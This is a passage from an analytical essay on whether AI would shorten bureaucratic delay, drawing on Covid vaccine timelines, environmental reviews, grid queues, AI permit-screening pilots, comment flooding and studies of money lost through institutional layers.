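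Administrative and physical delay are also hardest to separate in trials. Until February 2026 the FDA normally wanted two trials showing that a drug worked, and it now wants one. Faster paperwork wouldn't have shortened the second trial, but a rule change can remove it. Cancer drugs, which the FDA has long approved on a single main trial, took a median of 7.9 years to reach US patients with reimbursement, compared with 9.3 for all drugs. Researchers attribute part of that difference to the single trial, but warn that approving drugs on less evidence can lead to withdrawals later. A company might run the second trial anyway if doctors or insurers wanted to see it, so only part of the time it takes is due to the regulator.

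### The Covid vaccines of 2020

Yudkowsky claims that people can design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. This claim is easy to check against the vaccine that Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Main kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published genome to finished design | 10–13 January | 3 | Processing |
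| First doses made, tested and cleared for use in a trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 | Physical, with some processing |
| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 | Physical, required by rule |
| Large trial, up to the application | 27 July–30 November | 126 | Physical, required by rule |
| Emergency review | 30 November–18 December | 18 | Processing |

He is right about the design, which took three days at most. An AI that did it in an hour would have brought the vaccine forward by less than 1% of the 343 days. But the emergency review was also short, at 18 days, or about 5% of the total. Moderna finished its first batch by 7 February and gave the first injection 38 days later. Quality tests on the batch took up some of that time, but even if paperwork had caused all 38 days, making both the paperwork and the review instant would have left 287 days.

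So the claim is true only if the trials count as bureaucracy. In one sense they do, because doses existed in February and the law kept people from getting them. But the trials also produced information that nobody had. CureVac designed a vaccine with the same basic technology, and in 2021 its large trial found it only 48% effective. Without trials, governments could easily have bought the wrong vaccine. Even then, they couldn't have vaccinated many people in February, because factories needed many more months to make enough doses.

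Some of the trial time was strictly physical. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait until enough of them had caught Covid to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups. Other parts depended on officials' choices. The FDA asked for a median of two months of safety observation after the last dose. Pfizer and BioNTech announced strong first results on 9 November but applied only on 20 November, when they had enough safety data. Researchers might also have got an answer sooner by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, but Britain, the first country to allow such a study with Covid, approved it only in February 2021.

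A much more capable AI might predict a vaccine's effects so well that a trial would add little information. But the regulator would have to trust the prediction to skip the trial, and it could hardly do that until trials had confirmed many of the AI's earlier predictions. The first vaccines designed this way would therefore still take about as long as Moderna's.

Moderna's Covid vaccine went from the first injection to authorisation in 277 days, compared with about ten and a half years for an ordinary drug. The biology was the same, so much of the ordinary timeline can't be physically necessary, but not all of that extra time is administrative. Governments paid in advance, so companies could prepare each phase before the last one had results, and tens of thousands of people volunteered. An ordinary company waits for results before it risks more money, and may need years to find enough patients.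 Part of the difference also comes from the disease, since Covid infections appear within weeks, while a dementia drug's effects may take years to show.

### The RECOVERY trial

Paperwork matters more when the rest of a trial is quick. Researchers at Oxford ran the British RECOVERY trial, which tested existing drugs on people in hospital with Covid. It enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after the researchers drafted the protocol, the plan for the trial. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

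The trial took 98 days from draft to result. If the researchers had first waited the usual 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, it would have taken 139 to 227 days, or 1.4 to 2.3 times as long, and hospitals would have kept treating patients without the steroid during the delay. Even if the paperwork had been instant, the trial would have needed about 89 days, because doctors had to enrol thousands of patients and follow each for up to 28 days.

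The researchers saved time by keeping the forms short and using records that the National Health Service already collected, and officials reviewed the plans quickly. These steps required a willingness to treat the trial as urgent, but not a highly capable AI. The drug was also already on sale, so nobody had to develop or manufacture a new one.

### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before funding it or allowing it on federal land. Only the projects with the largest expected effects need the longest kind of study, an environmental impact statement. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) examined about 32,000 reviews of energy-related actions and found that agencies handled 91% through categorical exclusions, which take days or weeks. Many of those actions were research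 grants or office tasks, however, so the figure is weak evidence of how likely a new power plant is to avoid a longer review.

The median time to complete a full environmental impact statement, from the official start to the final statement, fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews. Zapatka and Landau's median for low-carbon energy is longer, at 2.75 years, partly because they count up to the agency's decision and include older projects. Their median for solar power alone is 1.75 years.

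Very little of this delay is mandatory. The council's rules required agencies to wait at least 30 days between the final statement and the decision, but the median wait was 2.8 months. The rule explains about a third of that wait, and the council concluded that something else was delaying the decisions. Nobody can say how much of the two years before the final statement went to processing and how much to queues, because agencies didn't consistently track when work on a statement had stopped. Some of the delay is physical, as when biologists have to wait for the right season to survey a species.

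The formal review is only part of the time it takes to get a solar farm running. Resources for the Future's *How Long Does It Take?* examines 32 solar projects that completed an impact statement between 2009 and 2023. The formal review took 27 months on average. Of the 21 projects with a known application date, 12 had waited more than two years for the review to begin. Of the 24 that developers didn't abandon or replace with a new plan, nine needed at least four more years after approval to start operating. None of the 16 with complete records went from first application to full operation within five years, and nine took at least seven.

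If a seven-year project skipped the average review, it would still take nearly five years. But four of the 24 farms were running within two years of approval, so construction can be quick. If every permit, lease and grid agreement were also instant, the project would take perhaps two years. That estimate is rough, because the four fast projects may have been unusually easy. It also treats everything except construction as administrative, although some developers went bankrupt, ran short of money or redesigned their farms when solar panels became cheaper than the mirrors they had planned.

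The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. The solar figures are consistent with this for the formal review. They are less consistent with the idea that administration as a whole matters little, because years passed before the review began and developers often had to get a grid connection after it ended.

Lawsuits had a smaller effect on wind and solar projects than one might expect. Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* reports that opponents sued over 12 of 32 solar projects and 8 of 16 wind projects. Three projects ended at least partly because of the lawsuits, and six had significant delays. But on average, the surviving projects that faced lawsuits took about as long after their reviews as those that didn't.

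### What faster reviews have changed so far

In 2023, Congress set a two-year deadline for impact statements and capped their length. Zapatka and Landau found that the average energy-related statement then shrank from 317 pages to 269, but that 35% still exceed the 300 pages allowed for the most complex projects. They haven't yet tested whether the deadline works. Under a July 2025 law, applicants who pay 125% of the cost of the review get a one-year deadline, an option listed in the *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026).

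The Trump administration has gone much further. In January, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the repeal of the government-wide review rules. Some energy and mining projects can get permits in under 28 days under the Interior Department's emergency procedures, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026). Wind and solar projects don't qualify.

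If a review can be cut from two years to four weeks, most of the two years can't have been physical work or unavoidable reading. The department didn't need superhuman AI to shorten it. But *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint* (Soraghan, 2026) reports that agencies often leave public comment out of the shorter reviews, and that environmental groups have sued over nine projects reviewed without it. If judges send some of these back, part of the saved time will be lost.

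It is still unclear whether the whole process is faster. Ted Boling, a lawyer who worked on permitting in government for decades, told Soraghan that agencies haven't released enough good data to tell. For gas pipelines, the time between the staff's environmental review and the commissioners' decision fell from 178 days under President Biden to 102 days under President Trump, up to December 2025. Part of that drop reverses an earlier rise under Biden, and it saves two and a half months on projects that take years.

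Official durations can also mislead. Alex Herrgott, whose organisation lobbies for faster permits, says agencies used to demand months of studies before they would accept an application as complete and start counting the time, but that they have stopped. If so, applicants have saved time that the statistics don't show. An agency could also meet its two-year deadline by moving work to before the official start, which would save applicants no time.

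An agency can also do part of its review before anyone applies, by studying a whole region or technology and then writing a shorter statement for each project. Zapatka and Landau found that these shorter statements took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones, though the samples were small. The advance studies took a median of 914 days, so this approach reduces delay only if several projects use the same study or the agency starts early enough.

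### Electricity for data centres

A data centre needs permission to draw power from the grid, and the generators that supply it need permission to connect. The best waiting-time figures are for generators. The American Public Power Association reports that, in the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's July 2026 data, the median US power project took well over three years from request to signed connection agreement in 2025. The median time from request to operation was more than five years. Data centres apply separately as customers and wait up to seven years in some regions, but there are no equally good national data on their waits.

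If agreements were instant, about two of the five years would remain, though this estimate is only approximate because it subtracts one median from another. Most of the time saved would be queue time and engineers' processing time, which AI at the grid operator could reduce far more than AI at the developer.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) reports that plants built between 2000 and 2007 took a median of less than two years from requesting a grid connection to operating, including construction, while those built between 2018 and 2024 took more than four. Advanced Energy United (2026), a trade association, gives a median of 60 months in the queue in 2025, up from 20 in 2005. Building a power plant hasn't become three times slower, which suggests that some of the added delay is administrative. But part of it is physical, even though it occurs while the developer waits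 for an agreement, because many new plants need new lines or substations first, whereas earlier plants could use spare room on the grid.

Faster agreements also wouldn't get every project running two years later. At the end of 2025, projects with 536 gigawatts of capacity had a draft or signed agreement with the grid operator but weren't operating, up from 408 gigawatts a year earlier. Developers withdraw more than 40% of capacity after signing. With an agreement, they still need land, local permits, buyers, loans and equipment.

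In its latest *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency names both connection delays and equipment shortages as limits on the growth of data centres. If every developer in the United States received a connection agreement tomorrow, they would all order transformers and turbines at once, and most would move from the grid operator's queue to a manufacturer's. That second wait wouldn't be administrative, because officials couldn't end it by signing faster. A quick agreement could save a single developer about three years, but speeding up agreements across a whole country might save each developer much less until suppliers had expanded. Developers who generate power on site avoid the grid operator's queue but still have to wait for equipment.

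### More ideas than experiments

Scientific research offers some early evidence of where delay moves when AI speeds up part of the work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

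Amdahl's law would predict this, but a growing backlog doesn't mean that research has stalled. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and tests eight, so its backlog grows by two a month. If AI gives it twenty ideas and helps it test ten, the backlog grows by ten a month, five times as fast, even though the laboratory is doing 25% more experiments.

The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and many of the researchers who surveyed them work for Google, which sells AI. The survey also recorded scientists' opinions about what slows them down and did not measure the delays. Still, their answers suggest that experiments are often the next obstacle. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that the experiments robots can run so far are mostly some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments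 are much harder to automate.

A backlog can include several kinds of delay. A test of an idea about ageing in mice may be held up because the ethics committee has yet to meet, because the animal house has no space, or because the mice need time to grow old. Faster paperwork would shorten the first delay and more money the second, but neither would shorten the third.

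## Whether AI reduces paperwork or multiplies it

Offices that decide on permits, benefits and asylum claims have begun to use AI, and some have published processing times from before and after. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the average time to process a claim fell from 141 days to 81. FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that an automated decision-support system helped. But the average also depends on staffing and the number of incoming claims, so we can't tell from these two figures how many of the 60 days AI saved.

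*City earns national AI 50 award for innovative permit review technology*, from Honolulu's Department of Planning and Permitting, compares two groups of home builders. Those who first ran their plans through CivCheck, an AI tool that looks for errors before submission, got a decision in 32.5 days on average, while the others waited 73 days. Clariti, which owns CivCheck, took these measurements in early 2026 from only 19 permits that used the tool and 17 that didn't. Applicants chose whether to use it, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

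Civil Beat, a Honolulu news organisation, found in city data that the median wait for a new building permit fell from four months to two and a half after the city replaced its permit software in August 2025. For commercial buildings, whose owners couldn't yet use the AI application checker CivCheck, the median rose from 85 days to about four months. The city also changed how it measures the wait. Staff used to spend months checking that applications met basic requirements. Applicants who use CivCheck now do this themselves, and the official clock starts only when they have finished.

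The medians also seem to leave out everyone who is still waiting. Only 30% of applicants under the new system had a permit within eight months, up from 20% a year earlier, so the 2.5-month median can only describe the permits that the city issued. The rise is probably a real improvement, though the later start of the clock may account for part of it.

In 2024, Britain's Home Office tested two AI tools with officials who decide asylum claims, using comparison groups. One tool summarised interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other searched the government's information about applicants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case, about a third of the time officials spent reviewing transcripts, and that the search tool saved 37 minutes. The officials logged their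 own times. The 23 minutes don't account for the work of specialists who checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete.

The most careful of these tests found no time saving. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, officials at Colorado's unemployment office must send one or both of them follow-up questions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built an AI system that suggested topics and drafted the questions, then ran a randomised trial on real past claims. The system did much better than the office's historical record, and officials liked it. But officials who worked without it in the same trial did equally good work in about the same time.

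A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the Colorado system look like a success. Perhaps the officials without AI took more care because they knew researchers were watching, or had more time per case than they would at their desks. Either explanation is a reason for caution about the figures from Honolulu and the Department of Veterans Affairs, where nobody assigned cases at random. The trial suggested that AI might make different officials' work more consistent. Its result is also for a system that had to run on the state's own computers, which ruled out the strongest commercial models.

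Single tasks can speed up far more. In 2025 Marty Makary, the head of the US Food and Drug Administration, repeated a reviewer's remark that Elsa, the agency's AI assistant, had cut two to three days of work to six minutes, R&D World reported. Even if other reviewers could match that, the task is only one part of a review that lasts most of a year.

### Fewer rounds of review

In permitting, AI may save more time by preventing mistakes than by helping officials read faster. In Seattle, each round of corrections takes about a month. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a test of the AI pre-screening tool on 29 applications that staff had already checked for completeness. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending applications back. The tool covered 55 of those reasons and caught 48 of the 55.

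The city estimates that the median time to pass the completeness check would have fallen from 54.5 days to 29 if applicants had corrected those errors before filing. Automating every check might reduce it to 8. The later review of the building's design would shrink less, from 161 days to between 117 and 146, because about six teams review each plan at the same time and each round lasts until the slowest team finishes. These projections assume that applicants fix every error the tool finds.

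City of Bellevue's *Transforming Bellevue’s Permitting System* (2026) reports a similar test on 276 old permits, in which the share of complete first submissions rose from 22% to 67%. An incomplete application adds at least two to four weeks, so this could save a lot of time if real applicants followed the tool's advice. Staff time savings have been small so far. Staff estimated that AI assistants saved them 152 hours in one month, or about 46 minutes for each of the nearly 200 people with access.

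The simple queueing model, in which a case spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) months at an office that can decide μ cases a month and receives λ, shows why fewer rounds matter so much. If each application needs c reviews on average, and μ now counts reviews, an application's total time at the office becomes

c/(μ − c·λ)

Suppose an office receives ten applications a month and can do 36 reviews in that time. In Honolulu's comparison, applicants who didn't use CivCheck went through 3.4 rounds of review on average. At that rate the office would have 34 reviews to do each month, close to its limit, and applications would spend an average of 1.7 months there. CivCheck users averaged 1.4 rounds. With reviewers working at the same speed, that would reduce the load to 14 reviews a month and the average time to about two days.

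New filings could easily use up this gain. If applications rose from 10 to 25 a month, the office would have 35 reviews to do, and the average would rise back to 1.4 months. At 26 applications it couldn't keep up, and the backlog would grow until people stopped applying or the office expanded.

Small savings of officials' time can matter for the same reason. If an asylum case took fifteen hours of work (an invented figure) and AI saved one hour, an office that decided ten cases a day could decide 10.7. If 9.9 cases arrived each day, the average time to a decision would drop from ten days to a little over one.

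### When filing becomes cheap

Applications can increase quickly even without AI. The City of St. Louis's *Building Division Data* records a 25% surge in permit applications in the two months after the city moved them online. The city thinks the move probably caused the surge, which may have contributed to delays. An office working at 90% of capacity couldn't keep up with a 25% increase, because it would receive 11.25 cases for every ten it could decide.

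A much larger surge of claims hit US unemployment offices during the pandemic. Magesh and colleagues note that the share of payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%. Fraudsters filed many of the claims, but millions of others came from people who had lost their jobs, so an office couldn't reasonably have treated them all as abuse.

Some of the extra filings AI makes possible will also come from people who are entitled to help. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes caseworkers who use AI to fill in benefit forms, which gives them more time to talk with clients and tell them about other programmes. Clients who then apply lengthen the queue, but they are the people those programmes are meant to serve.

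### Forms as a filter

The effort of filing has also kept out people with little chance of success. Suppose a permit is worth V to an applicant, the chance of getting it is p, and an application costs c to prepare. Filing is worthwhile only if

p·V > c

If a permit is worth $100,000 and an application costs $5,000, applying is worthwhile only with at least a 5% chance of success. If AI cuts the cost to $50, a 0.05% chance is enough. The office then receives many more hopeless applications, which look as professional as the rest, and each one still costs as much to read.

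A US federal agency has to invite public comments on a proposed rule before adopting it, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant comment. The economist James Broughel argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that the expense of writing a good comment used to give officials useful information, because somebody who paid for expert analysis and a lawyer's time probably had something at stake and something worth saying. AI lets anyone produce a comment that looks as though experts and lawyers worked on it.

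Mass-produced public comments were a problem before AI could write them. Broughel cites a New York Attorney General investigation, which found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fake.

He compares the likely result to the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose half the used cars are worth $10,000 and half $2,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay about $6,000 at most. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so most of the cars for sale are bad, and buyers who realise this will pay only $2,000. The good cars disappear from the market, even though people would have paid what they were worth.

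With comments, officials' attention plays the role of the price. Suppose an agency has time to read 200 comments closely. If it receives 200, half of them from experts, it reads everything the experts sent. If 9,800 machine-written comments that look just as good also arrive, a random sample of 200 will include about two from experts. An expert who spent weeks on a comment now has a 2% chance that an official will read it closely. Some experts stop writing, which gives officials even less reason to read the comments.

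Akerlof's result depends on buyers being unable to inspect the goods. A buyer with a good mechanic has much less to fear from lemons, and an agency with capable AI could read all 10,000 comments and check their claims against published data. It would have more trouble checking the local knowledge that makes some comments valuable. If a commenter writes that a valve at his plant freezes every January, an AI in Washington may be unable to tell whether the valve exists or the commenter is a real person. The agency would need to verify identities or visit the plant.

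The old filter also favored those with money. Broughel acknowledges that the largest regulated firms have long dominated the process, and that wealthy parties sometimes flood agencies with technical material to make it too expensive for others to take part. A small business with a good argument might now be able to compete with them by using AI to write it up.

An office can take a deposit and return it to applicants who succeed, which restores the filter without making anyone waste effort. In the permit example, a $5,000 deposit would put the break-even chance at 4.8%, about the same as when the application itself cost $5,000. An applicant with a 90% chance would lose only $500 on average. The proofs of land and money that ESIG recommends for grid connections work in a similar way. Deposits make much less sense for unemployment claims, because the people with the best claims often can't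 pay. They also make much less sense for comments, because citizens have a right to send them.

### Caputo and Broughel on what agencies would do with AI

Broughel wrote his essay in reply to "AGI's Bureaucratic Future" by Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Caputo expects bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps to grow with it, because he sees it as the system through which a society perceives, reasons, decides and remembers on a large scale. AI could improve all four and also make agencies "scrutable", meaning outsiders could follow how they reach decisions.

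Broughel objects that Caputo describes what agencies could do but neglects what their officials want to do. If officials make most decisions outside the formal process and write the formal reasons afterwards, better AI will give them better-looking reasons for the same decisions. He expects government to become much more active but no more effective, unless reforms make agencies accountable for results.

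Some of his own evidence suggests that the formal process matters more than this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 52 offices that make rules, and almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. But the offices were reporting on themselves, and a substantive change can still be minor.

In a note published with the essay, Caputo answers that AI might change the incentives too, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies directly. He concedes that the outcome is uncertain and that legal reform will probably be necessary. His reply is strongest where bad decisions have survived because checking them was too expensive. Few people can afford to read a ten-thousand-page file today, and an AI could cheaply expose contradictions between the agency's stated reasons and its data, though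 it couldn't expose a motive that nobody wrote down.

More oversight would probably also mean more paperwork. A company that wanted to block a rule could have its AI search a million comments for a significant one that the agency had failed to answer. The agency's best defence would be to have its own AI answer all of them. The rule might take no longer than before, but no person could read the file without help. An agency that still had to write its answers without AI would have serious difficulty defending the rule.

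### Simplification and competing goals

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI could replace bureaucracy at all. Farrell introduces their argument, from a May 2026 paper, in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project). Farrell and Shalizi start from Herbert Simon's idea that people need institutions because their minds are limited. Institutions help by simplifying. A census category or a permit class ignores most of what is true about a person or a building so that officials can deal with millions of them.

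Every way of simplifying information favours somebody. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system was so technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar conflicts over AI, which also leaves things out when it compresses information, in ways that are even harder to describe.

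Farrell and Shalizi make two arguments that apply differently to highly capable AI. The first is that AI models do well on average but badly in unusual cases. In a small example from Seattle's test, CivCheck flagged four applications for lacking a land survey that staff had decided to waive. One of these projects was on a steep site, but the slope didn't matter because all the work was inside an existing basement. Today's tools may well miss such details. A system that matched the best people at most intellectual work would probably notice the basement, although Farrell and Shalizi think any successor to today's models would still have blind spots.

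Their other argument doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Agencies have to pursue conflicting goals, such as quick relief for the unemployed and long-term economic recovery, and no calculation can show how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Even if an AI could predict perfectly that a factory would bring 500 jobs and spoil a river, the town would still have to choose whether to allow it. People who lost would want a hearing, a record and an appeal. This is a good reason to expect some administrative friction to remain, but the delays needn't last years, since a town can hold a hearing in a week if everyone has had time to prepare.

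Farrell also distinguishes two groups who want AI to fix government. One wants officials to carry out their leaders' orders more exactly. The other wants to free officials from detailed instructions so that they can use their judgment. This difference could greatly affect paperwork, because a leader who distrusts officials can use AI to demand and read a report on every decision, while one who trusts them can abolish many reports.

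### Graeber's iron law

The anthropologist David Graeber thought that attempts to cut red tape usually produce more of it. In *The Utopia of Rules* (2015), he called this the "iron law of liberalism" and applied it particularly to reforms meant to bring market forces into government.

Permit offices provide some evidence that new software can add work. When Bakersfield, California, replaced paper applications with digital forms in 2023, rooftop solar permits took longer because staff had to learn the system and enter data. Honolulu made its previously optional AI check compulsory for eligible home builders on 1 September 2026, adding a step before an application counts as filed. Builders in Seattle had worried that such a tool could become another hurdle if the city introduced it badly.

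AI could also plausibly increase paperwork. When an official asks for an extra report, most of the work has always fallen on the applicant, but the official has had to read it, which limits how much she asks for. If AI reads it for her, that limit disappears. Applicants who have AI may hardly notice the longer forms, while those without it would face more work than before.

But Bakersfield also shows that the law has exceptions. In 2025 the city introduced a platform that issues simple solar permits instantly, and a city official told Lorinc that this had reversed the earlier slowdown and let staff concentrate on complex permits. The platform removed the wait for a decision, which the digital forms hadn't done because staff still had to decide each application.

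### Who pays for a filing, and whether offices keep up

AI is more likely to reduce paperwork where applicants pay what their filings cost the office. Fees from extra applications then cover the staff or computers needed to handle them, much as drug companies' fees helped the Food and Drug Administration shorten its reviews. Where filing is free, or the fee doesn't reflect the work involved, more applications can leave an office worse off. Honolulu processed about 40% more permits in the first eight months of its new system, but its fee revenue fell by about half, partly because no large commercial project had cleared review.

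The other condition is that the office speeds up as fast as its applicants do. The table starts with an office that can decide ten cases a day and receives nine.

| Filings a day | Office decides 10 a day | Office decides 15 a day | Office decides 30 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 day per case | 0.17 days | 0.05 days |
| 13.5 | Backlog grows by 3.5 a day | 0.67 days | 0.06 days |
| 27 | Backlog grows by 17 a day | Backlog grows by 12 a day | 0.33 days |

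If filings and decisions both triple, each case takes a third of the time it took before, so waits can shrink even when decisions grow no faster than filings. But falling behind temporarily can cause long delays. Suppose an office decides 10 cases a day and filings jump from 9 a day to 27. If the office needs two years, or 500 working days, to triple its own rate, 8,500 cases are waiting by then. It can now decide 30 a day, but 27 new ones keep arriving, so clearing the backlog takes more than eleven years. Someone who applies when the backlog is largest waits over a year for an answer.

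Applicants will probably adopt AI before agencies do. A developer can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Seattle began its test in March 2025 and was still writing the report in June 2026. Stateline's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* reports that the city was then looking for funding and wasn't ready to adopt the tool fully. The Home Office finished its tests in December 2024. Eleven months later, the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that all asylum decision-makers had the search tool but that the summaries were still in development (Norris 2025, *Asylum*). Ho, Martin and colleagues blame US agencies' slowness on decades without the legal flexibility and technical resources to modernise.

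The gap should be smallest for cases with clear rules and little to dispute, such as rooftop solar panels, where a city can let software decide. A large factory needs several agencies to agree, its neighbours may object, and staff may have to judge whether an unusual design is safe. Honolulu's commercial permits got slower while its residential ones got faster, and the commercial permits are a better guide to what a factory owner should expect in the next few years.

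## How resources are lost as they pass through institutions

Institutions slow down what passes through them and also lose some of it. Resource leakage is the share of money, effort, information or authority that is lost between its source and its intended use. Researchers can measure it for one grant or order, but the term has no single technical meaning for a whole civilisation because it covers very different losses.

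Officials can divert money to themselves or their allies. Institutions also spend money on administration before any reaches the work. Reports become less accurate as they pass up to the people in charge, and orders are followed less closely as they pass down. These four losses have no common unit, so nobody can add them up into a percentage that a society loses. A stolen dollar still buys something for the thief, a clerk's salary may pay for useful oversight, and the harm from a misleading report has no obvious dollar value.

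### The layer formula

The simplest calculation supposes that each administrative layer passes on the same share a of whatever it receives. After n layers, the share that arrives is

a^n

| Share each layer passes on | 1 layer | 3 layers | 6 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |

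If resources pass through six institutional layers and each layer passes on 90% of what it receives, only about 53% of the original amount gets through, although no single layer looks especially wasteful. Halving the loss at every layer, from 10% to 5%, helps about as much as removing three of the six layers.

The idea comes from economists who were thinking more about orders than money. Gordon Tullock, a former American diplomat, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that an order moves further from what its author wanted at each level, because every subordinate has to interpret it. Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), proposed a "Law of Diminishing Control": as an organisation grows, the people at the top control less of what it does.

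Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, gave the argument a mathematical form in which each subordinate carries out a fraction of a superior's intentions. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or picture along a chain and each person saw only the previous version. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, it had become a recognisable cat. Williamson thought control would weaken with each layer even if subordinates were honest and shared all their superior's aims. A chief executive's attention is also limited, so she knows less about each part of a bigger firm.

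He concluded that this loss of control is the fundamental limit on the size of firms. Suppose every manager oversees ten people and earns 50% more than each of them. Suppose also that a worker whose efforts all served the owner's aims would produce goods worth twice the worker's wage, after subtracting the cost of materials. Each new level lets the firm employ ten times as many workers, but if a is 90%, useful output rises only ninefold. In Williamson's model, the most profitable size is then 10,000 workers. A firm with 100,000 workers would make about a third as much profit, and a firm with a million would lose money.

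If a is 93%, the most profitable firm in this example has ten million workers, and at 95% it has ten billion, more than the world's population. The exact figures therefore mean little, but they suggest that slightly better communication could make much larger organisations workable. Canbäck noted in a 2002 doctoral thesis that no American business at the time had more than a million employees or more than ten levels. Walmart and Amazon have both passed a million since, so if there is a limit on firm size, it can change.

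The formula also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake once it enters the chain. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could correct mistakes, and that firms might then grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015) that a copy can never be more faithful than the original. That is true when each person hears only from the previous one. But a worker who can read the owner's original order doesn't depend on the chain, and neither does an owner who visits the factory.

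### Measuring diverted money

The economist Arthur Okun used a similar picture for money in *Equality and Efficiency* (1975). He imagined carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, and asked readers how much could leak before they would stop. In his own example, he would have carried on until the leak reached 60%. The leak included administrative costs and the income lost when taxes and benefits lead people to work or save less. Better administration would do little to reduce that lost income. Okun's question is still useful because a programme can lose a lot of money and still be worth having.

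In practice, institutions can lose far more than 60% of the money that passes through them. Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *Local Capture*, compared the grants that Uganda's government sent to primary schools between 1991 and 1995 with what 250 schools recorded receiving. On average, schools received 13% of the money, and most received nothing. The average share was still only 22% in 1995.

Nearly all of the loss occurred at one layer, the district offices. The central government released well over 90% of the money, and often all of it, and district records confirmed that it had arrived. District officials and politicians then seem to have used it largely for patronage. Reinikka and Svensson considered whether the districts had spent it on other public services, but found no sign of higher spending elsewhere. The layer formula would be a poor guide here, because almost all of the possible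 improvement would have come from fixing the district offices rather than the average layer.

Few parents knew that the grant existed, so officials could keep it without attracting attention. Withholding teachers' pay was riskier because teachers knew what they were owed. Even so, a fifth of salary payments in 1993 went to teachers who didn't exist. *The Power of Information in Public Services* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2011) later found that regularly informing schools and parents about the grants reduced the diversion, and that enrolment and learning improved.

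Audits are the more traditional remedy. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested them in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before building began, Olken told a random selection of villages that they were certain to be audited. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages certain to get one.

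An audit cost $335 and reduced the missing money by $468. Olken estimates that villagers gained more than that, because each dollar of stolen materials made the road wear out sooner and cost them $3.41 in lost benefits. But nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when everyone knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of the violations were procedural, and the evidence was rarely good enough to prosecute anyone. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to relatives, perhaps because stealing had become harder.

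Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the amount of missing money hardly changed on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reexamined the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that villagers' participation reduced losses where there was no special audit, but had no effect where there was one. Adding a second check to an institution may therefore save much less than the first one did.

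### Losses and delays in the same system

Governments can sometimes reduce losses and delays together. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied biometric payment cards that the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced for a rural jobs programme and for pensions. The state introduced the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. In the jobs programme, the share of money that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, from about 31%. Workers were also paid 5.8 to 10 days sooner, which shortened the wait by 17% to 29%.

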